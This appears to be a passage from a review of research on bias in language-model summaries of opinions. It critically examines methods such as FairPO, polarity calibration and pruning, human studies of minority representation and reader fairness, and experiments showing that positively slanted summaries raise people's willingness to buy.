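| People | 0.141 | | 0.152 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.175 | 23.1 | 0.213 | 42.4 |
| Flan-T5 before calibration | 0.178 | 29.2 | 0.161 | 43.8 |
| Flan-T5 after calibration | 0.153 | 28.4 | 0.139 | 43.7 |

Calibration reduced the distance by about 14% on both kinds of text and hardly changed the overlap with human summaries. In one example, the original summary of hiking boot reviews contains only praise, while the calibrated one ends with "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use."

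Lei and colleagues seem to have used the same classifier to give the rewards and to measure the results, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits that classifier. Ratings from four human annotators support the gain independently of the classifier. On a scale where 0 means no bias, they gave the calibrated summaries 0.35 and the uncalibrated ones 0.45.

Lei and colleagues conclude that summarisers exaggerate the majority opinion. Their main evidence is that the models wrote overly positive summaries of products with mostly positive reviews, but a model biased towards praise would do the same. Rewarding summaries whose tone matches the reviews would reduce either error, so the method's success doesn't show which one the model was making.

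### Training on pairs of summaries

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained models on pairs of summaries, one fairer than the other. Their method, FairPO, creates each pair by altering the input:

1. The model summarises a set of texts, and a program works out which side the summary over-represents most and which it under-represents most.
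2. The program removes some of the over-represented side's texts, amounting to 10% of the set, and the model summarises the rest.
3. The program starts again from the full set, removes the same number of texts from the under-represented side, and the model writes a third summary.
4. The summary with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the "chosen" one, and the summary with the worst score becomes the "rejected" one.

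The program removes three tweets from a set of 30, which should produce summaries that differ more in fairness than three attempts at summarizing the same input would.

The next stage builds on a standard technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen summaries more likely and rejected ones less likely. It uses a margin that compares the model's current probabilities with those from before training:

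margin = β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the chosen summary) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected summary)]

Training raises this margin and concentrates on pairs where it is still small. But each pair concerns only one input, so a model could improve on most of them and still lean slightly towards complaints overall. FairPO therefore gives every summary a weight. For each side, the weight of a chosen summary is:

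weight = 2 ÷ (1 + (O ÷ U)^(C ÷ τ))

Here O and U measure how strongly recent summaries have over-represented and under-represented that side, C measures how much this summary over-represents it, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose τ is 1 and recent summaries have under-represented praise twice as strongly as they have over-represented it, so O ÷ U is 0.5. A chosen summary with extra praise (C = 1) gets a weight of 1.33, and one with too little praise (C = −1) gets 0.67. For rejected summaries the ratio is inverted, so training pushes hardest against those with too little praise. The program averages the weights over all sides.

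Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 inputs from each of three collections: Amazon reviews, political tweets, and tweets for or against a target. Each cell in the table gives Equal Coverage, then Coverage Parity, both averaged over the three collections and multiplied by 100. Lower scores mean fairer summaries.

| Model | Original | Shares stated in the prompt | Ordinary DPO | FairPO |
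|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 / 1.30 | 4.80 / 0.79 | 4.72 / 0.94 | 4.53 / 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 / 1.57 | 4.68 / 0.88 | 4.39 / 1.03 | 4.04 / 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 / 1.35 | 4.78 / 0.65 | 4.46 / 0.62 | 4.15 / 0.46 |

FairPO reduced Coverage Parity by 62% to 73%, but Equal Coverage by only 12% to 21%. The models largely stopped favouring particular sides consistently, but a typical summary kept most of its unevenness. Much of that unevenness must therefore have favoured different sides on different inputs.

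Li and colleagues also retested the policy-gradient method behind polarity calibration on Llama 3.1 8B. Both scores barely changed, from 5.14 to 5.07 and from 1.30 to 1.27. Polarity calibration is designed to meet the proportional standard, so it can work without improving coverage.

To check quality, Li and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a model built to evaluate text, to compare summaries from before and after each change. FairPO's summaries won slightly more often than they lost on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. Stating the shares in the prompt made summaries much worse in some models. For Gemma 2, summaries written with that prompt lost more often than they won, by 43 to 51 percentage points.

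The human test is less convincing. Annotators compared 30 pairs of summaries, one by a model trained with FairPO and one by a model trained with ordinary DPO. They found the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the DPO summary fairer in nine. Li and colleagues report a significant difference, but if each summary were equally likely to be chosen, FairPO would win at least 18 of those 27 pairs about 6% of the time. The annotators didn't judge summaries from the original models, so the test doesn't show how much fairer the training made the summaries.

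### Removing weights from the model

A model's weights are the numbers it uses in its calculations. Pruning sets some of them to zero, usually so that the model needs less memory and computing power. In *Less Is More?*, Huang and colleagues pruned TinyLlama, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with several methods and measured the fairness of their summaries. The more weights they pruned, the less fair the summaries generally became, even where the usual quality scores stayed about the same. A company that checks only those scores before releasing a pruned model could miss the loss of fairness.

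Pruning methods differ in how they pick the weights to remove. Wanda, an existing method, runs sample texts through the model and multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signal, or activation, that reaches it. It removes the weights with the smallest products because they contribute little. Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, "high gradient, low activation" (HGLA), which also uses the gradient, a measure of how much a small change in the weight would change the output:

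score = size of the weight × strength of its input signal ÷ gradient

HGLA removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose two weights have the same product, 0.2, but the first has a gradient of 0.1 and the second 0.4. Their scores are 2 and 0.5, so HGLA removes the second weight before the first, although the second affects the output more. Methods designed to preserve performance would keep it. In early trials this rule sometimes ruined the model, so the researchers rescaled the gradients to stop them from dominating the score.

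The sample texts all come from one side, such as 128 sets of right-leaning tweets. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that low-scoring weights do almost nothing while the model processes that side's texts but still influence what it writes, so removing them could make the summaries less biased.

The table shows how the SPD error of Llama 3 8B changed on political tweets. Positive numbers mean the summaries were fairer than the unpruned model's.

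| Weights removed | Wanda, right-leaning samples | HGLA, right-leaning samples | Wanda, left-leaning samples | HGLA, left-leaning samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.106 | −0.060 | −0.132 | −0.232 |
| 20% | −0.142 | −0.004 | −0.140 | −0.134 |
| 30% | +0.082 | +0.119 | −0.183 | +0.043 |
| 40% | −0.128 | +0.170 | −0.156 | +0.092 |

HGLA made Llama's summaries less fair when it removed few weights and fairer when it removed many. The other models didn't follow this pattern. With right-leaning samples and 40% of the weights removed, Gemma improved by 0.112 and TinyLlama got worse by 0.258. Across all the models, sample texts and amounts of pruning in the published tables, HGLA beat Wanda in 26 of 48 comparisons on SPD, about what chance would produce, and in 34 of 48 on BUR.

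These figures give little support to the hypothesis about idle weights. If HGLA found weights tied to one side, left-leaning and right-leaning samples should have had opposite effects, but at 30% and 40% both made Llama fairer. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of sample texts mattered less than the choice of pruning method. The test tweets were evenly split, so a pruned model could also have improved its score by following its input less closely and writing something bland about both sides.

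For a human test, Huang and colleagues chose TinyLlama with 30% of its weights removed and negative reviews as samples, a setting that had already scored well. Annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries from five pruning methods. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, starting every method at 1400. HGLA scored highest at 1450.6, followed by SparseGPT at 1420.3 and Wanda at 1404.2. A 30-point lead means an expected win rate of about 54%. Reversing the result of one comparison between the top two would have changed their gap by about 32 points, enough to erase it. The annotators didn't see summaries by the unpruned model, so the ratings can't show that pruning made TinyLlama fairer.

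### Weighing the opinions before writing

In the film study by Aghaebe and colleagues, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters first extracted the critic's verdicts on seven aspects of the film from each review. Each aspect has two possible verdicts, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a program picked the one with the smallest total distance from the critics' views. A separate language model then wrote the summary.

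With these settings, this method gives the same result as majority voting, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative. The total distance is a sum over aspects, so taking the majority verdict on each aspect minimizes it. The writing model's input shows that the critics disagreed only when there is an exact tie.

One result is therefore puzzling. Llama 3.1 8B working from these majority verdicts got the highest score for showing disagreement clearly, 6.8 out of 10, up from 3.3 when it combined the reviews itself. GPT-4.1, which gave the scores, may have counted a mix of positive and negative verdicts as disagreement. For the film *The Words*, the pipeline's summaries praise the performances and visuals and criticise the plot and pacing. These verdicts concern different aspects of the film, so every critic could have agreed with all of them.

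With the pipeline, the models' prevalence scores ranged from 6.2 to 7.0, compared with 1.3 to 6.9 when the models combined the reviews themselves. Most of the earlier spread therefore came from how the models handled the reviews, though the lowest scores partly reflect unusable text. The small models' improvement also depended on a much larger model, which had processed every review first.

### Choosing a representative input

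Marozzo and Iannicelli, writing in July 2026, control which texts the model reads and don't change the model itself. Classifiers label every opinion by sentiment, topic and emotion, and a program picks a small sample with the same proportions as the whole collection. In the simplest version, each category has a quota. If 60% of a hotel's reviews are positive, a sample of 20 has 12 places for positive reviews. The program goes through the reviews from most to least relevant and takes each one that fits the remaining quotas. Two slower versions compare the sample's whole distribution with the collection's at every step.

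Quotas preserve the input mix more reliably than random sampling does. If 25% of reviews are negative, a random sample of 20 will contain two or fewer negative ones about 9% of the time. In the toaster example, where a length limit raised the positive share from 44% to 88%, quotas would have kept it near 44%.

GPT-5 summarised samples of 20 reviews or posts, and the researchers compared the results with its summaries of the full collections:

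| Sample of 20 chosen by | Topics recovered (F1) | Similarity to the full summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment only | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment and topic | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, topic and emotion | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The samples cut the text the model had to read by about 97%. Matching the shares of positive and negative reviews did not by itself preserve their topics, because a sample can have the right number of complaints but the wrong mix of topics. Even the full method may miss unusual complaints, such as one about a rare defect, because it measures relevance by how often a review uses words from the main topics.

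Marozzo and Iannicelli suggest that their samples lead to less biased summaries, but their test can't establish this because it compares the summary of a sample with the model's own summary of the full collection. If GPT-5 omits every complaint from both summaries, they will be very similar and the method will score well. The results show that a good sample can replace the whole collection, but not whether the model summarizes either one fairly.

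### What the repairs imply about the cause

FairPO provides the clearest evidence that models create some of the lean themselves. A short period of training removed most of the consistent lean in three models. The test inputs were the same before and after, so they didn't make that lean unavoidable. Evidently, the models could already write fairer summaries, and training only changed how they usually wrote them.

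On Amazon reviews, FairPO reduced the unevenness of single summaries, lowering the three original models' Equal Coverage scores from between 0.080 and 0.084 to between 0.062 and 0.069. Sentences copied at random from Amazon reviews scored 0.062 in the earlier coverage study, though the comparison is rough because a copied sentence usually matches few other reviews, which keeps its score low. Still, much of the unevenness that remained after training may come from squeezing eight reviews into 50 words. On tweets for or against a target, the trained models scored between 0.021 and 0.025, compared with 0.013 for random sentences, so there may be more unevenness left to fix.

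A successful repair can also hide the original fault by adding an opposite one. Suppose a model exaggerates whichever side is larger, and training it on products with mostly good reviews teaches it to add a complaint to every summary. Its scores on popular products could improve, but it would treat unpopular products more harshly than before. To rule this out, researchers need signed errors from before and after the repair, measured with each side in the majority in turn. Lei and colleagues chart the direction of the error for every product before and after calibration, but they didn't vary the mix of reviews. Li and colleagues report only averages over all their inputs, while *REFER* separates the three mixes but leaves out the signs.

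### Why a better score need not mean a better summary

In the polarity study, Lei and colleagues trained a model with a reward only for matching the tone of the reviews. The distance in tone between reviews and summaries fell to 0.125, lower than the 0.141 for summaries written by people. But the overlap with those human summaries also fell, from 29.2 to 25.2, which suggests that the model matched the tone partly by losing content. Adding rewards for content and fluency restored most of the overlap but reversed about half of the improvement in tone.

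A summary can get a perfect proportional score and still be useless. Suppose 15 of 20 reviews praise a kettle and five report that the handle came off. One summary reads: "Buyers love this kettle. It is excellent. It is well worth the money. Some were disappointed." Three of its four statements are positive, the same proportion as in the reviews. Another summary says that the kettle boils quickly and looks good, but that the handle came off for five of 20 buyers and scalded two of them. Half of its statements are negative, so it misses the proportional standard by 25 percentage points, but only this summary warns shoppers about the handle.

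## Studies with readers and with the people summarised

The two kettle summaries in the last section would probably lead shoppers to different decisions, but no automatic score can confirm that, so researchers have to study people. They can ask the people who wrote the tweets or reviews whether a summary represents them, ask readers whether it seems fair, or record what readers choose after reading it.

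### Asking people whether a summary represents them

The largest such study is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which produced a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers wrote five open-ended questions, such as how AI has changed people's lives, and five two-sided ones, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. They recruited 300 Americans for each question, 3,000 in all, through Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. They aimed for samples that represent the US population, so the most committed partisans should have had less influence on the input than they do on X.

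Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these comments, some from as few as 10. Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six per summary. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared the summary with a second one.

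The judges hadn't written any of the comments, so the models never read the judges' opinions. A judge with a rare opinion might give a low rating because none of the 10 commenters shared it, even if the model summarised the comments fairly. These ratings therefore can't show whether a bias came from the comments or from the model.

The researchers also measured how well summaries represent the comments that were in the summarising model's input. A summary of 300 comments needs 300 ratings, one from each commenter's point of view, so they trained a scoring model to predict them. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it estimates the ratings that person would give. They trained it on 3,600 of the judges' responses and kept 900 for testing. They then used it to rate summaries by 18 language models against every comment in each summary's input.

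On the 900 test responses, the scoring model's predictions of how well a summary reflected a person's opinion had a correlation of 0.50 with the real ratings, so they explain only about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. None of the general-purpose language models tried as judges exceeded a correlation of 0.4 on any rating. The researchers also checked whether the scoring model ranked the five original summarisers as people did. For representativeness, the rank correlation was 0.60, but two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation at least that high about 18% of the time.

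### Who counts as the minority

The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. For the questions about tariffs and AI's effect on people's lives, they collected 1,000 new comments on each question and asked every participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. They counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" as the rest. They also used automatic outlier detection to find comments unlike the others.

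Both definitions can put people in the wrong group. The participants answered a question about the country, not about the other comments, so an opponent of tariffs who believes that most Americans support them would count as a minority even if 700 of the 1,000 commenters also opposed them. Outlier detection uses the comments, but it may pick one because it is rambling or off topic, and a good summary could leave that comment out.

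The two definitions of the minority have different weaknesses but gave similar results, which is reassuring. Every model represented the minority less well than the rest when participants classified themselves, and most models did when outlier detection was used instead.

### How large the gap is

The scoring model's scale runs from 0 to 1, but ratings from 1 to 5 take up only the middle half of it, from 0.25 to 0.75. The researchers needed the rest for the comparisons between summaries. One point on the rating scale is therefore 0.125 on the scoring model's scale, which allows a conversion:

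| Groups compared | Gap, 0 to 1 scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.0011 | 0.01 |
| Minority and the rest, ten questions | 0.0364 | 0.29 |
| Self-declared minority and the rest, AI's effect on life | about 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Self-declared minority and the rest, tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.64 |

Across the ten questions, the gap is equivalent to 29 out of every 100 people with minority opinions rating the summary one point lower than they would have in the majority. Every model had such a gap. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 in representativeness, so being in the minority lowered a commenter's representativeness rating by a good part of that difference. The researchers suggest that the gap was largest on tariffs because few people commenting on that question said they were in the minority, which made their comments easier to overlook.

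The size of the minority gap, about 0.3 of a rating point, is a better measure of how badly the models treat minorities than its ratio to the random gap, which is more than 30. Two random groups should differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. With four times as many comments, the random gap would typically halve and the ratio would double to over 60, even though the summaries would represent minorities as well as before. The random groups do show that chance doesn't explain the minority gap.

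### Whether the scoring model favours common opinions

The ratings behind these gaps came from a scoring model rather than from people, so the model could be responsible for part of the gaps. In its training data, judges with common opinions probably gave higher ratings, because most summaries contained something close to their own views. A model that learned this pattern could give any common opinion a high score without comparing it closely with the summary. Its scores would then show a gap even if a summary stated every minority opinion in full.

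The random groups don't rule this out, because each has roughly the same mix of common and rare opinions. An imprecise scoring model can also hide a real gap, since its predictions tend to stay close to the average rating.

Researchers could test for this by adding a clear statement of each minority opinion to the summaries. If the gap remained, the scoring model would be the cause. They could also sort the 4,500 judges by how common their opinions were and compare the ratings they gave in person, which would avoid using the scoring model.

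Even if human raters confirmed a gap, it would not necessarily be bias that the model created. Suppose 270 commenters support a policy and 30 oppose it, and a ten-sentence summary gives the opponents two sentences. That is twice their proportional share, so by the proportional standard the model has made opinion look more evenly divided than it is. But the supporters' eight sentences can cover most of their reasons, while the opponents' two may miss several of theirs, so the opponents could still rate the summary lower. By the coverage standard, this would be a failure to represent the minority.

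The models' input included all 300 comments, so a search step or length limit can't explain what they left out. The order of the comments doesn't seem to explain it either, as an earlier section described. But the researchers didn't swap the majority and minority on any question, and their prompt asked for "an overall summary", which could mean a summary of the general view. We therefore can't tell from the gap whether a model exaggerates majorities, or whether it would represent the same opinion better if more people held it.

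### What readers call fair

Readers usually have no comment of their own in a summary, and they judge it differently from the people whose comments are summarised. Shandilya and colleagues studied such readers by making summaries with a known bias from tweets about the 2016 US election and the MeToo movement. They used their program FairSumm, which copies tweets in proportions the user chooses.

Six annotators, three men and three women aged 18 to 30, read 50 tweets on each topic and listed every distinct opinion they found. They then rated summaries of 15 tweets on a four-point scale from "very fair" to "very unfair" and gave their reasons. Nobody told them who had written the tweets.

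| | Election tweets | MeToo tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in the 50 tweets | 17 pro-Republican, 17 pro-Democratic, 16 neutral | 25 by men, 25 by women |
| Summaries rated | 13, ranging from no pro-Republican tweets to no pro-Democratic ones | 8, ranging from none by men to 14 by men |
| Ratings followed the balance of groups | Yes | No |
| Main reason given | Balance of both opinions and political groups | Balance of opinions |

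Shandilya and colleagues conclude that fair representation of opinions is central to what readers consider fair. The MeToo results support this, but they don't show that readers are indifferent to proportions, because the annotators couldn't see the writers' gender, and a man and a woman may well have written the same thing about MeToo. The election tweets are closer to the case of one-sided political summaries, because the groups were sides of an argument. Most annotators called a summary of these tweets very unfair when it leaned heavily to either side.

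The annotators also rated how well each summary represented each opinion on the combined list, from −1 for absent to 1 for complete. Shandilya and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal these ratings were. The more unequal a summary's ratings were, the more annotators called it very unfair, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.94. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, had correlations of only 0.51 to 0.64 with the share of annotators who called a summary very fair.

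The comparison favours the new measure because the same six people gave both the fairness ratings and the opinion ratings. Someone who notices that a summary has dropped several opinions will probably mark it down in both. Each correlation is also based on only six to eight summaries. The formula has a problem as well, because the Gini coefficient is meant for quantities that can't be negative. Unless the researchers shifted the ratings first, two opinions rated 1 and −0.5 would give a coefficient of 1.5, above the usual maximum of 1.

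### What this means for the choice of standard

The reader study's design doesn't let us conclude that readers prefer the coverage standard to the proportional one. The inputs were balanced, so the same summary would meet both the equal and proportional standards. Shandilya and colleagues had also picked tweets that didn't repeat each other, so hardly any opinion would have appeared in many more tweets than another. The annotators therefore never had to decide whether a view with 20 supporters should get more space than a view with one.

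DeliberationBank leans towards coverage for a different reason. Participants can tell whether a summary contains their own opinion, but they can't judge its proportions without knowing what the other 299 people wrote. Asking them about their own opinion therefore measures something close to coverage, whatever standard they would choose if they had read all the opinions.

Both studies support a modest requirement, that a summary should not leave out a distinct opinion if it has room for it, but neither shows how much space that opinion should get. Researchers could show people 20 kettle reviews, two of which report a loose handle, and ask which of three summaries is fairest: a proportional one, one that gives each opinion equal space, or one that mentions every point and states how many buyers made it. The proportional standard also assumes that readers use space to judge how many people hold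 an opinion, which neither study tested. To test this, researchers should ask a separate group who saw only a summary to guess how many of the 20 buyers complained about the handle.

### How a change of tone affects purchases

Readers might dislike an unfair summary but buy the same things anyway. Alessa and colleagues, whose work on softened reviews is discussed above, first measured only how models changed the tone of a text. An anonymous reviewer objected that they had not tested whether this affects people's decisions, and the revised paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), added an experiment.

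In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or model-written summaries, each based on a single review. The reviews were neutral or negative, and the researchers used only summaries that misrepresented them as positive.

| | Original review | Summary with a false positive tone |
|---|---|---|
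| Said they would buy the product | about 52% | about 84% |
| Price they would pay | | 4.5% higher than after the original |

The share of people who said they would buy was 32 percentage points higher among those who read the summary than among those who read the review, which makes summary readers about 62% more likely to say so. UC San Diego misreports this as 32% more likely. The effect on price was much smaller. Someone who would have paid $50 for a headset after reading the review would pay about $52 after reading the summary.

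Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference in purchases. In a comparison of two groups with two possible answers, this value can't exceed the number of observations, so with 70 participants they must have counted choices, not people. If the two conditions had equal numbers of choices, the figures imply about 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. One person inclined to buy can supply ten choices in favour of buying, so the test makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, even if each person had made only one choice, a difference of 32 percentage points between two groups of 35 people would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

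It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the false tone, because a summary is also shorter than the review and may leave out irritating details. The experiment had no third condition in which people read a summary with the correct tone, so it can't separate the harm done by changing the tone from the effect of summarising.

### How often such changes happen

UC San Diego also reports that summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases, but most of those changes were not the kind that had this effect on shoppers. In the Amazon results for the first four models, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The softened praise described earlier was more common, and it might make people less likely to buy.

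If 4% of summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, purchases would rise by about 1.3 points overall, which could still matter to a shop. Even that estimate may be too high, because the researchers chose extreme examples for the experiment.

The 4% may not apply to ordinary reviews either. Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they chose the 1,000 longest Amazon reviews the models could process. These averaged 2,180 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words, and a review of that length usually includes both good and bad points.

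Faulty labels could account for some of the changes. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the tone, matched the customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of the pairs would seem to change tone even if no summary did. The rates for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models were close to this, between 14.5% and 16%. The errors probably aren't independent, since a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label, so mislabelling should account for less than this estimate.

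One published example shows how a label can mislead. In the review, a customer likes a tablet's apps and low price but finds the storage too small and is returning it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the apps, the storage and the return. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counted as a change in framing, even though a shopper would learn much the same from either text.

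Each summary was based on a single review, so a mix of opinions can't have caused any real change of tone, but the experiment also couldn't test the effect of leaving out one side's reviews. Researchers could test that by writing two summaries of the same backpack reviews in the same tone, only one of which mentions the low-quality straps, and comparing how many people choose the backpack.

The same reviewer raised the possibility that human summarisers might change the tone just as often, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study doesn't settle this. They argued that people couldn't write as many summaries as shops produce with models, so what matters is whether the models' errors are acceptable. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how large a change in tone must be to affect a purchase.

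### Political opinions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had people interact with models that had a partisan bias. Those people were significantly more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own party. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but the correlation was weak. Political opinions might still be harder to shift than opinions about a headlamp, because people often hold them before they read anything.

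A summary of tweets tells readers what other people think, whereas a biased chatbot can keep arguing its case and answer their objections. If the summary leaves out one side, readers may keep their own opinion but conclude that hardly anyone shares it. An experiment on slanted political summaries should therefore ask readers both which candidate they prefer and what share of the public they think supports each candidate.

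The researchers would also need to vary the input and the summary separately to trace any effect to its source. One group could read a faithful summary of lopsided tweets and another a lopsided summary of balanced tweets, with the same split between left and right in both summaries. Readers can't see the tweets behind a summary, so both groups would probably react similarly, even though the model added bias only to the second summary by the proportional standard.
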